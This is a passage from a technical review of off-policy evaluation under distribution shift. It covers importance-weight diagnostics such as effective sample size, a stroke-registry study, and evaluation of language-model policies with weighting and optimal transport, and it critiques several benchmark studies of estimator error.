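The value of a policy trained to withstand changes still varies with the environment. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust training methods with 6 standard ones under 220 simulated changes to control tasks. Both groups scored lower at the most severe level of shift than at the mildest. The robust methods scored higher on average at every level, but their lead fell from 10.3 points at the mildest to 5.1 at the most severe. A method's intended purpose did not reliably predict which changes it handled best.

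The researchers also tested the strongest online and offline methods on two tasks that combined several changes, one with the hopping robot Hopper and one with a robot that pushes objects. Changes in dynamics lowered scores the most in both tasks, followed by delayed actions for Hopper and a moved goal for the pushing robot. All the changes together did more harm than any single change and reduced both methods' scores to less than half of their original values. An evaluation that tests one kind of shift at a time can therefore be too optimistic.

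The size of a change also predicted its effect poorly. In a test of a robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions, the strongest blur altered the images by 13 percent but reduced performance to a third of its original level. A change in brightness altered the same images about seven times as much and had almost no effect. A distance based on pixel values would have wrongly ranked the brightness change as the more harmful of the two.

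## Estimating the shift from a finite log

The previous sections mostly treated the logged and target distributions as known. In practice, an analyst has a list of records, each with an importance weight that is often an estimate. Simple summaries of those weights can show that a few records dominate the result, but they are much worse at showing that the log lacks important cases, because missing records have no weights.

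### Summaries of the weights

The *effective sample size* of a weighted log is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of records when all weights are equal, and falls towards 1 as one record's weight comes to dominate the total. In the running example, a typical log of 1,000 decisions has 900 weights of 0.556 and 100 weights of 5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,778, so the effective sample size is $1{,}000^2/2{,}778 \approx 360$, or 36 percent of the log. This percentage estimates $1/(1+\chi^2)$.

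The mean weight should be close to 1. In this example its standard error is 0.042, so a mean of 0.8 would suggest missing support or wrong weights. The largest weight's share of the total, 0.5 percent here, shows how much the estimate depends on one record.

None of these numbers depends on the rewards, but the precision of the estimate does. Suppose action 1 succeeds half the time and action 2 always succeeds. With self-normalised weights, the 1,000 logged decisions then give an estimate about as precise as one from 770 decisions collected under the target policy, because the outcomes of action 2, which get the large weights, are all the same. If action 1 always succeeds and action 2 succeeds half the time, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 230 such decisions. The effective sample size is 360 in both cases.

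A log can also seem to show little shift because the important records are missing. In the earlier rare-action example, most logs of 500 decisions contain no use of action 2, which the target policy takes once in twenty decisions. Every weight in such a log is 0.951, so the effective sample size is 100 percent of the log. A single use of action 2 would lower it to 19 percent, and the correct large-sample figure is 29 percent.

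If the behaviour policy is known, the analyst can detect this problem in two ways. The first is to check whether the weights average about 1. Here they average 0.951, and because they don't vary, ordinary noise in the weights can't explain the shortfall. This check doesn't work if software has rescaled the weights to average 1. The second, available in a one-step problem, is to calculate the mean squared weight from the two policies' probabilities in each logged context, without using the logged actions. This gives the correct 29 percent even if action 2 never occurs in the log.

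Over many steps, the second check would require knowing the dynamics, which are unknown. The 100,000 ten-step episodes discussed earlier are equivalent to about four episodes from the target policy, but a typical log contains none of the very rare episodes that make the figure so low. The effective sample size computed from its weights would be roughly 50, or roughly 200 if the log also happened to contain no episode with seven uses of action 2. The diagnostic therefore looks better when the log captures less of the target policy's behaviour.

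### When the weights are estimates

An analyst who has samples from both distributions can estimate their ratio by training a classifier to distinguish logged records from target records. With equal numbers of each, the classifier's odds for "target" estimate the importance weight. With 1,000 decisions from each policy in the running example, action 2 appears 100 times in the log and 500 times in the target sample, so the odds are 5. Large weights are sensitive to small errors in the predicted probability, since a change from 0.99 to 0.995 raises the weight from 99 to 199.

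More often, the analyst has no target records and estimates the behaviour policy instead. Suppose the estimated probability of action 2 is 0.05 instead of 0.1. Its weight doubles to 10, the mean weight rises to 1.47, and the unnormalised estimate of the success rate is an impossible 1.08. The effective sample size falls to 21 percent. If the estimated probability is 0.2, the effective sample size rises to 68 percent, almost double the correct figure, although the self-normalised estimate is 0.66 instead of 0.70. An error that flattens the weights therefore makes the log look more informative than it is.

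Checking the mean weight reveals both of these errors, but it can fail to reveal errors that cancel. Suppose half the patients are mild cases and half are severe. Doctors give action 2 to 2 percent of the mild cases and 18 percent of the severe ones, but the analyst's model ignores severity and predicts 10 percent for everyone. The weights still average exactly 1, and the effective sample size is still 36 percent, although it would be 14 percent with correct weights. If 90 percent of mild cases and 40 percent of severe cases recover regardless of treatment, the target policy's true recovery rate is 0.65. The estimate is 0.56 because most of the records with action 2 are severe cases.

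Correct weights average 1 within every group of contexts, not only overall. The weights here average 0.64 among mild cases and 1.36 among severe ones, so the analyst can tell they are wrong. If the records don't include severity, the analyst can't make this check, and the error becomes hidden confounding.

### A stroke registry with 94 effective patients

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated learned policies for preventing further strokes, using records of 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. Each patient had two decision points, the acute phase and discharge, with six drug combinations to choose from. For the main policy, the effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21 percent of the log, and the largest weight was $9.8\times10^{14}$.

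If both figures describe the same weights, the behaviour model was almost certainly badly wrong for some patients, so the 0.21 percent partly reflects the model's errors and is a poor measure of the real overlap. An effective sample size of 93.6 means that the sum of the weights is at least $\sqrt{93.6}\approx9.7$ times the largest one. The average weight is then at least 200 billion, when it should be 1. A weight of $10^{15}$ from two decisions also means that the behaviour model gave each of the two treatments the patient received a probability of about 3 in 100 million, yet even the rarest of the six options went to 1.7 percent of patients at discharge.

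Rhee concluded that importance sampling was unusable and relied on fitted Q-evaluation, calling it the "least problematic" option. This avoided the extreme weights but left no useful independent check. A doubly robust estimate with weights capped at 10 differed from the fitted Q-evaluation estimate by 0.055, eight times the improvement Rhee was trying to measure.

That improvement over the doctors was 0.0069 with a standard reward based mainly on disability after three months, and 0.0101 ($p=0.0002$) with an added penalty for early deterioration. A sensitivity analysis suggested that only a very strong unmeasured factor could explain the larger figure. The $p$-value is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from 15 cross-validation runs on overlapping data and mostly reflects variation between runs.

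Rhee then used a separate model to predict outcomes from information available at admission, and subtracted those predictions from the reward. The improvement fell to 0.0025 ($p=0.291$). In a smaller group with one-year outcomes, it fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee attributes the original gains to "reward-embedded confounding". Sicker patients receive more intensive treatment and have worse outcomes, so the fitted value function may count the effect of severity as an effect of treatment.

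The fall is good evidence that the original gains were unreliable. Both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting a prediction based only on admission data can't change the true difference between two fixed policies. The change must come from errors in the fitted values or from the policies themselves, which Rhee retrained for each reward. The three-month rewards also differ because the standard one includes an extra penalty for death. Severity explains most of the variation in outcomes, so a small error in fitting its effect can easily exceed a treatment effect of 0.01. Confounding by factors missing from the registry would affect both versions of the reward.

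A separate analysis without a sequential model found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes for any treatment comparison. So Rhee's practical conclusion, that the registry gives no reliable evidence of a better policy, seems right.

### Making the weights even does not add overlap

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested weighting on language models, where one "action" is a whole response. Five policies answered the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The logging policy was the model Llama 3.3 70B. The others were a copy of it with a different random seed, the same model with a changed prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful policy. GPT-5's scores served as the true outcomes. A much cheaper model also scored every response, and the researchers used a sample of GPT-5's scores to correct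 that model's scores.

The raw weights were almost useless, so the researchers stabilised them. Their procedure fits the weights as a rising or falling function of the cheap score. It can also mix in a constant weight of 1, and it picks the mixture that gives the weighted rewards the least variance. An optional last step shrinks the weights towards 1 until their variance is at most 1. With that step, the effective sample size can't fall below 50 percent of the actual sample size, however little the policies overlap.

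Stabilising the importance weights raised the effective sample size to between 82 and 99 percent, yet the estimates ordered only 47 percent of policy pairs correctly. Scoring fresh responses from each policy ordered 94 percent correctly. Ranking the unhelpful policy last and the others at random would get about 70 percent right.

This failure happened largely because stabilising evened out the weights. If every weight is 1, the effective sample size is as large as it can be, but the estimate for every policy is the log's average. The unhelpful policy's stabilised weights were close enough to 1 to limit how far its estimate could move from that average. If the scores in the log average 0.75, about what the ordinary policies earned, no pattern of scores between 0 and 1 could bring the estimate below 0.56, while the policy's true value was at most 0.48.

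The same explanation fits the size of the errors. For the other policies, stabilised weighting had a typical error of 0.025, about the same as the error from scoring fresh responses. Those policies had similar values, so an estimate near the log's average was nearly right for all of them but useless for ranking them.

Landesberg and Narayan give a different explanation, based on a limit to precision. Let $\mathcal T$ be a set of prompts and responses that has probability $\alpha$ under the target policy and $\beta$ in the log. The standard error of an importance-weighted estimate is then at least

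$$\frac{\sigma_{\mathcal T}\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\mathcal T}},$$

where $\sigma_{\mathcal T}$ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any given prompt and response in the set, and $\chi^2_{\mathcal T}$ is the chi-square divergence between the two policies within it. The proof counts only the variance that comes from outcomes in $\mathcal T$. In the running example, take $\mathcal T$ to be action 2, with $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.1$ and a success rate of 80 percent. For 1,000 decisions, the limit is 0.020, and the actual standard error of ordinary weighting is 0.041.

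To apply the bound, the researchers let $\mathcal T$ contain the responses typical of the target policy. They calculate how improbable each response is under the target model, averaged per token, and set the cut-off so that 90 percent of the target's own responses qualify. The share of logged responses that also qualify is the *target-typicality coverage*. The last column of the table gives $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$, the part of the precision factor that comes from this coverage.

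| Target policy | Raw effective sample size | After stabilising | Target-typicality coverage | Published precision factor | Part due to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Changed prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 | 1.3 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 | 2.1 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 | 1.8 |

Low coverage accounts for little of the published factors. The policy with the largest factor has the best coverage of the three that differ from the logging policy. If the factors follow the formula, nearly all their size comes from $\chi^2_{\mathcal T}$, the unevenness of the raw weights within the typical region. The bound doesn't apply to the stabilised estimates, because its proof assumes exact importance weights. The researchers also did not measure $\sigma_{\mathcal T}$, which is only the variation in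 GPT-5's score when it grades the same response again. If GPT-5 always gave the same score, the bound would be zero.

Errors in the response probabilities also contributed. The identical copy should have had weights of exactly 1 and a coverage of 90 percent, but its effective sample size was 26 percent and its coverage 80 percent. If the errors in the log weight were normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.2 would be enough to lower the effective sample size this much. For a 200-token response with independent errors, that is only about 0.08 per token. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of these errors from that of the lack of overlap.

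In a simulation with exact probabilities, coverage for medium and large shifts fell from over 80 percent to under 1 percent as responses grew from 25 to 400 tokens, and the error of importance weighting rose from about 0.02 to 0.5. Whole-response weights can therefore fail even when the probabilities contain no errors. The simulation does not support the stronger claim that every method based only on logs must fail, because the simulated outcome depended only on the first token. Weights for that token alone would have been unbiased, with a variance that does not grow with response length.

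The 94 percent for fresh responses comes from a different kind of evaluation, one that requires running the target policy. That is cheap for a chatbot but may be unacceptable for a medical treatment. Fresh responses also don't remove every effect of policy shift. The correction to the cheap scores was learned from the logging policy's responses, and the corrected estimate for the unhelpful policy was 0.31 too high. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the correction on 50 to 200 expensively scored responses from each new policy.

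### Matching responses by meaning

Many companies don't reveal the probabilities of their models' responses. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, avoid them by comparing what the responses say. Their method needs human ratings for an old model's responses, unrated responses from the new model, and an automatic judge that can score both. It estimates the new model's value as

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\{g(z_i)-\hat g(z_i)\},$$

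where $\tilde z_j$ are the new model's prompts and responses, $z_i$ the old model's, $g$ the human rating and $\hat g$ the judge's score. The second sum corrects the judge's errors, with more weight on old responses that resemble the new ones.

An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. OTROPE then chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and minimize the Wasserstein distance between the weighted old responses and the new ones. Because the weights are not fixed in advance, the exact solution to this *optimal transport* problem assigns each new response's share of the weight to the nearest old response. In practice, a smoothing term spreads the weight over several neighbours.

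Suppose the judge overrates short answers by 0.2 and scores long ones correctly. Short answers make up 90 percent of the old model's responses and half of the new model's. An unweighted correction would subtract 0.18. If the embedding separates short answers from long ones, OTROPE puts half of the weight on short answers and subtracts the correct 0.10.

The weights can't become arbitrarily large, as probability ratios can, but the method matches every new response to its nearest neighbour, even if nothing in the log resembles it. The method therefore needs the old responses to cover the same region of the embedding as the new ones, and the judge's errors to change smoothly across that region. The distance remaining between matched responses is worth reporting, because multiplying it by the maximum rate at which the judge's error changes with distance gives a limit on the bias. The guarantee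 also weakens in high dimensions. If the embeddings effectively vary in ten dimensions, halving one term of the error bound takes about 1,000 times as many rated responses. Xiang and colleagues reduce the number of dimensions before matching.

They tested OTROPE on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2, a collection of rated model responses. A model's value was the share of comparisons it won, as judged by several small language models together. With the main embedding, OTROPE had the lowest average error in all eight combinations of target policy and way of combining the judges. The table shows the errors for GPT-4, including those from a test with a simpler embedding based on word counts.

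| Judges combined by | Embedding | OTROPE | Doubly robust, with estimated ratios | Unweighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mixture | Neural | 0.049 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| Weighted mixture | Word counts | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| Majority vote | Neural | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.124 |
| Majority vote | Word counts | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.124 |

In the majority-vote results, OTROPE's error nearly quadrupled with word counts, and the doubly robust estimate became slightly better. This suggests that OTROPE is less robust to the choice of embedding than Xiang and colleagues conclude. With the weighted mixture, the unweighted correction also improved greatly, so much of OTROPE's gain probably came from a better combined judge. The doubly robust estimates used ratios from a classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how OTROPE would perform against doubly robust estimates based on accurate probabilities.

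OTROPE also had a lower error than a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, used as the only judge. But only OTROPE used human ratings to correct its judges.

### Confidence intervals that account for shift

An ordinary confidence interval does not account for error in the weights. If the weight of action 2 in the running example is set to 4 when the correct weight is 5, the estimate is 0.62. With a million records, the 95 percent interval is about 0.62 ± 0.002, which excludes the true value of 0.70.

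One remedy is to widen the interval by the largest bias the weights could cause. Correct weights make the weighted average of any function of the action over the log equal its average under the target policy. With the wrong weight, the two averages differ by up to 0.1 for functions between 0 and 1. Adding this difference to the sampling error gives an interval from about 0.52 to 0.72, which contains the true value.

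In *Distributional Shift-Aware Off-Policy Interval Estimation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) account for both the bias from wrong occupancy weights and the sampling uncertainty when estimating over many steps. A more flexible class of functions reduces the bias but increases the sampling uncertainty, so an interval that accounts for only one of them can be misleadingly short. They design their method to reduce both at once. It accepts records that depend on one another and logs from a mixture of unknown behaviour policies, as long as rewards and next states follow the environment's usual rules.

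To account for distribution shift, they add a penalty $G(w)$ that is zero when the weight is 1 and grows as the weight moves away from it. With $G(w)=(w-1)^2$, the average penalty is the chi-square divergence. In the identity on which the method builds, the penalty changes the quantity being estimated from $J(\pi)$ to

$$J(\pi)+\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[G(w)\big].$$

A negative $\lambda$ lowers the result for policies that are far from the log. If the running example has $\gamma=0.99$ and both policies visit the same states, the target policy's value is 70, and $\lambda=-0.01$ lowers it by 1.78. The analyst chooses $\lambda$ based on how cautious they want to be about a shift, so the adjustment doesn't estimate the actual error. It also depends on estimated weights, so it can't reveal a region that the log never sampled.

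### Where the thresholds come from

Published thresholds for these diagnostics are mostly conventions.

| Threshold | Used by | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size of at least 10% | Rhee | Credited to a 2007 paper by Kang and Schafer on estimating a mean from incomplete data |
| Effective sample size of at least 30% | Landesberg and Narayan | Limits the increase in variance to a factor of about 3.3 |
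| Target-typicality coverage of at least 70% | Landesberg and Narayan | Set for detecting differences of about 0.02 with about 5,000 prompts |
| Tail index of at least 2 | Landesberg and Narayan | Below 2, the variance of the weights is infinite |

Only the last one, which concerns the tail index, marks a mathematical boundary. The tail index measures how quickly large weights become rare, but the analyst has to estimate it from the largest weights in the log, which may not include the largest possible weights. The 70 percent rule is hard to justify from the precision bound alone, because at 70 percent the coverage part of the formula raises the standard error by only 8 percent.

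A percentage also doesn't account for the size of the log or of the effect. The running example passes both rules with an effective sample size of 36 percent, but its log has 20 decisions, so that is only about seven effective decisions. In the stroke registry, the 10 percent rule would require about 4,500 effective patients. Given how much disability scores varied between patients, it would take about 6,700 for an improvement of 0.0069 to be twice its standard error. The registry could therefore have passed the rule with too few effective patients to distinguish that improvement from noise.

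## Benchmark evidence on shift and evaluation error

A threshold for effective sample size, or for any other measure of shift, is useful only if the measure predicts an estimate's error. Researchers can check this in simulators, where they can run the target policy as often as they need to learn its true value. Errors tend to grow with the shift, but how much they grow varies widely between estimators, and two settings with the same measured shift can have very different errors.

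### Thirty-three estimators in eight environments

In 2019, Voloshin and colleagues ran the first large comparison, testing 4 forms of importance sampling, 8 direct methods and 21 hybrids. Their environments ranged from small graphs, where an episode can last two steps, to the Atari driving game Enduro, with 1,000 steps. They ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true value, and measured each method's accuracy by dividing its squared error by the squared true value.

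No estimator was best in every condition. MAGIC, a hybrid that blends weighted rewards with fitted values, was the most consistent. When built on fitted Q-evaluation, it came within 10 percent of the best result in 30 percent of conditions, compared with 24 percent for fitted Q-evaluation alone and 5 percent for the best form of importance sampling.

As the policies moved further apart, fitted Q-evaluation and a method based on occupancy ratios stayed more accurate than importance sampling. Hybrids often did worse than direct methods on small logs but matched them on larger ones, and they did much better when the recorded state left out relevant information. Learned dynamics models did poorly in tasks with image inputs. In Enduro, no direct method clearly beat the plain average of the logged rewards.

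Voloshin and colleagues measured mismatch by the largest ratio of the two policies' action probabilities in any state, raised to the power of the number of steps, which is an upper limit on the weight of any trajectory. In one test, they started with short episodes and similar policies, then raised the measure to the same value either by lengthening the episodes or by making the policies less similar. Error grew tenfold with longer episodes and a hundredfold with less similar policies. They concluded that episode length is not always the main cause of error. The result also counts against their measure, because errors differed tenfold between two settings where it had the same value.

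Like the maximum density ratio, the measure ignores how often large weights occur. If the target policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, the mismatch is 65,536 both for a largest ratio of 2 over 16 steps and for a largest ratio of 16 over 4 steps. But the mean squared trajectory weight is about 100 with 16 steps and 4,650 with 4 steps, so a reweighted estimate would be far noisier in the 4-step case.

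### Matched and mismatched logs

The 2019 comparison used only discrete actions and assumed complete support. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) studied continuous control in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* and included logs with poor coverage. They built two groups of tasks from existing datasets.

In the RL Unplugged group, the logs come from the whole training history of agents that learned by interacting with the environment. Fu and colleagues trained the target policies on these logs, so the policies tend to visit states similar to the logged ones. In the other group, D4RL, the logs come from sources such as random behaviour, human demonstrations and partly or fully trained agents. Most of its target policies are snapshots of separately trained agents, whose behaviour may not resemble what was logged.

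Each estimator was scored in three ways. *Absolute error* is the gap between the estimated and true values. *Rank correlation* measures how well the order of the estimates matches the order of the true values. *Regret@k* is the gap in true value between the best policy overall and the best of the k policies with the highest estimates.

Rank correlation was 0.69 on RL Unplugged and 0.25 on D4RL. Distribution shift probably explains part of this gap, but the two also differ in tasks, rewards and target policies.

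The best estimator also differed between the benchmarks. On RL Unplugged, fitted Q-evaluation and learned dynamics models beat importance sampling and occupancy-ratio methods on all three scores. On D4RL, a version of fitted Q-evaluation had the lowest absolute error and regret@1, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ranked the policies better. Importance sampling ranked them better even though Fu and colleagues had to estimate the behaviour policy and add a little noise to deterministic target policies.

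### Errors in level and errors in ranking

The estimator with the lowest error may not rank policies best, because different kinds of mistake affect error and ranking. Suppose drug 1 cures 60 percent of patients and drug 2 cures 62 percent. Policies A, B and C give drug 2 to 30, 50 and 70 percent of patients.

In one situation, the log gives the correct cure rates, but patients at the new hospital are sicker, and each drug cures 30 percentage points fewer of them. In the other, the patients are the same, but the log has few records of drug 2, and the analyst estimates its cure rate at 58 percent.

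| Situation | True values of A, B, C | Estimates for A, B, C | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 0.306, 0.310, 0.314 | 0.606, 0.610, 0.614 | 0.300 | 1 | 0 |
| Few records of drug 2 | 0.606, 0.610, 0.614 | 0.594, 0.590, 0.586 | 0.020 | −1 | 0.008 |

The change in patients affects the estimates for all policies equally, so their ranking stays the same. The shortage of records has a larger effect on policies that differ more from the logged one, which reverses the ranking even though every estimate is close to the true value. In the language-model tests of Landesberg and Narayan, stabilised weights similarly gave small errors for most policies but a poor ranking.

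When the policy with the highest estimate is chosen, its regret, the gap between its true value and that of the best candidate, is at most twice the largest estimation error. Small errors therefore guarantee small regret, but not a good rank correlation when the true values are close together. Regret is the more relevant score for picking one policy, but deciding whether any of the policies is safe enough to use requires accurate estimates of their values.

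### Whether effective sample size predicts error

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested whether a measure of shift predicts error. The setting is a one-step problem in which an organisation can treat only a fixed share of people, and the target policy treats those with the highest predicted benefit. Li created the logs artificially and kept every logging probability at 0.02 or above, so no weight could exceed 50.

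Making the logging policy less random lowered the typical effective sample size only slightly, from 56 to 52 percent of the log. When the logging policy took the target policy's actions less often, the effective sample size fell much further, from 56 to 19 percent, and the share of cases in which importance weighting missed its error target rose from 8 to 32 percent. A benchmark that varies only the randomness of the logging policy may therefore vary the shift very little.

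Across different logging policies, a low effective sample size was a fairly good warning of large error. When one case with a large error and one with a small error were drawn at random, the case with the large error had the lower effective sample size 85 percent of the time. The relationship was weak when several policies were compared on the same log, which is what an analyst usually wants to do.

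The warning also depended on knowing the logging probabilities. When Li replaced them with estimates, importance weighting missed its target in 37 to 63 percent of cases, up from 6 percent. With a poor model of the logging policy, the 85 percent fell to 5 percent, so larger effective sample sizes were associated with larger errors. This may be because flattened weights raise the effective sample size while biasing the estimate, as in the running example. The doubly robust estimator's accuracy hardly changed.

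### Moving the behaviour policy away in steps

Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, came closer than most to varying only the shift. They created 50 test problems in each of four domains (grid navigation, tumour treatment, vehicle dispatch and sepsis). In each problem, they fixed the environment, the target policy, the horizon and the number of trajectories, then moved the behaviour policy away from the target policy in four equal steps of total variation distance, averaged over the states that the target policy visits.

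The paper's own estimator, InCOPE, is a neural network trained on thousands of simulated evaluation problems with known answers. At the largest distance between policies, it had a lower average error than six standard estimators in all four domains. In navigation and tumour treatment, its advantage became clearer as the policies moved apart, so a test using only similar policies would have shown it less clearly.

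An estimator can have a low error under a large shift without making good use of the log. Yu and colleagues trained a version of InCOPE without access to the log. Its average error in navigation was 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the full version, while the best standard estimator had an error of 0.95 in a separate test of the same kind. An estimate that doesn't use the log can't get worse as the log becomes less relevant, but it depends on how closely the training problems resemble the real one. When the researchers randomised the rewards in the training problems, InCOPE's error on tumour treatment rose from 0.66 to 3.83, above that of every standard estimator in the main comparison.

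The standard methods also ranked differently in that main comparison, which used small logs and mostly large shifts. The table gives mean absolute errors, which are comparable only within a column.

| Estimator | Navigation | Tumour | Dispatch | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted per-step importance sampling | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.98 | 2.33 | 13.25 | 0.47 |
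| Learned dynamics model | 0.95 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 0.21 |
| InCOPE, trained for each domain | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

Voloshin and colleagues recommended fitted Q-evaluation for small logs and severe mismatch, but here it did worse than importance sampling in three of the four domains. Much of the reversal probably comes from the implementation, which fits separate values for each time step and assigns zero to any state-action pair that the log lacks at that step. Dispatch has 96 pairs and at most 24 trajectories, so at every step at least three-quarters of the pairs are missing and are valued at zero, even though their average rewards are positive. The dynamics model pools data from all steps and has about a tenth of the error, so how an estimator handles missing data can matter more than which family it belongs to.

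### Choosing and revising estimators

Coverage also affects the choice between estimators. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for choosing among candidate value functions. The candidates came from simulations of Hopper with altered gravity or noise, so the logged data affected only the choice among them. That data was a mixture from the target policy and a very different one, and most selection methods made larger errors as the target policy's share fell towards zero.

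*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) tested a new selection rule on Hopper and on the benchmark of Fu and colleagues. The rule was often more accurate than the 2025 method on Hopper and about as good on the older benchmark. Adding occupancy weights improved it further in some tests with controlled overlap.

Learned simulators also look better in later work than in the 2019 study. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) generates short stretches of behaviour and joins them, steering the simulation towards the target policy's actions and away from the behaviour policy's. It reports lower error, higher correlation and lower regret than earlier methods on D4RL and Gym tasks. In a toy problem where the two policies turn in opposite directions, steering only towards the target policy left the simulated paths too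 close to the logged ones.

### A distance that predicts something else

Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, propose a measure of dataset quality called the *Bellman-Wasserstein distance*. It compares each logged action $a$ with a random action $a'$ in the same state, at a cost of

$$Q^{\pi_b}(s,a')-\|a'-a\|^2,$$

where $Q^{\pi_b}$ is the behaviour policy's estimated value function. An optimal-transport calculation then combines these costs into one number. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, this number is 0.006 for random data and 1,186 for expert data.

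The researchers compared the measure with the average score of policies that seven learning methods produced from each dataset, and found a strong correlation. This is evidence about how good a policy one can learn from a log, not about how accurately one can use the log to evaluate a given policy. The measure doesn't involve a target policy, so the expert log for Hopper scores 391 whether the analyst wants to evaluate an expert or a random policy, although the log is much better suited to evaluating the expert.

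The name is also somewhat misleading, because the squared difference between two actions is usually small next to value estimates in the hundreds, so the result mostly reflects the estimated value. It ranks the five standard datasets for each of three robots in exactly the same order as the average logged reward does. On additional datasets of their own, however, Asadulaev and colleagues report a stronger linear correlation for it than for average reward.

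### What a cleaner experiment would hold fixed

Most of these designs change something else along with the shift. D4RL's logs differ in both coverage and the skill of whoever produced them. Li's method of creating logs from randomised trials keeps fewer records when the logging policy is less random. Wang and colleagues' experiment with random data changed both the mixture and the size of the log, which grew. The world-model studies mostly varied policies and tasks together.

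Distribution shift can grow with the horizon even when the policies are fixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares seven estimators on the same logs as the horizon grows from 4 to 64 steps and both policies stay the same. The largest action ratio is 1.8. Voloshin and colleagues' measure raises this ratio to the power of the horizon, so it increases from about 10 to $2\times10^{16}$.

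The stepwise design of Yu and colleagues avoids several of these problems, but most measures of shift rise together as the behaviour policy moves away from the target policy. If the running example's behaviour policy moved from halfway to the full distance, total variation would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and chi-square from 0.19 to 1.78, so an increase in error would be consistent with either measure.

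The cleaner design for learned simulators, which uses one target policy and logs of equal size, would also suit other estimators. Using a single environment keeps the noise in each action's reward fixed. The logs should also have the same average reward, so that they differ only in behaviour policy. For example, three actions could succeed 50, 70 and 90 percent of the time, and the target policy could take them with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, giving it a value of 0.78.

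| Behaviour policy | Average logged reward | Chi-square | Standard error of ordinary weighting, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.70 | 3.05 | 0.054 |
| 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.021 |

The logs have the same average reward, so better or worse outcomes in the data can't explain the difference in error. Comparing measures of shift would also require behaviour policies that match on one measure and differ on another, such as equal total variation but unequal chi-square. In multi-step problems, the same approach could be used to compare occupancy distances with coverage coefficients that depend on the value function.

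They would draw several hundred logs from each behaviour policy to separate bias from noise, and set each estimator's options in advance. They could then fit the relationship between error and each measure of shift on some behaviour policies and test it on others. Each measure would need two versions, one calculated exactly from the simulator and one estimated from the log, because an analyst has only the estimate. To study rankings, they would evaluate several target policies on the same logs because, as Li points out, giving each candidate its own log compares pairs of policies and logs instead of policies.
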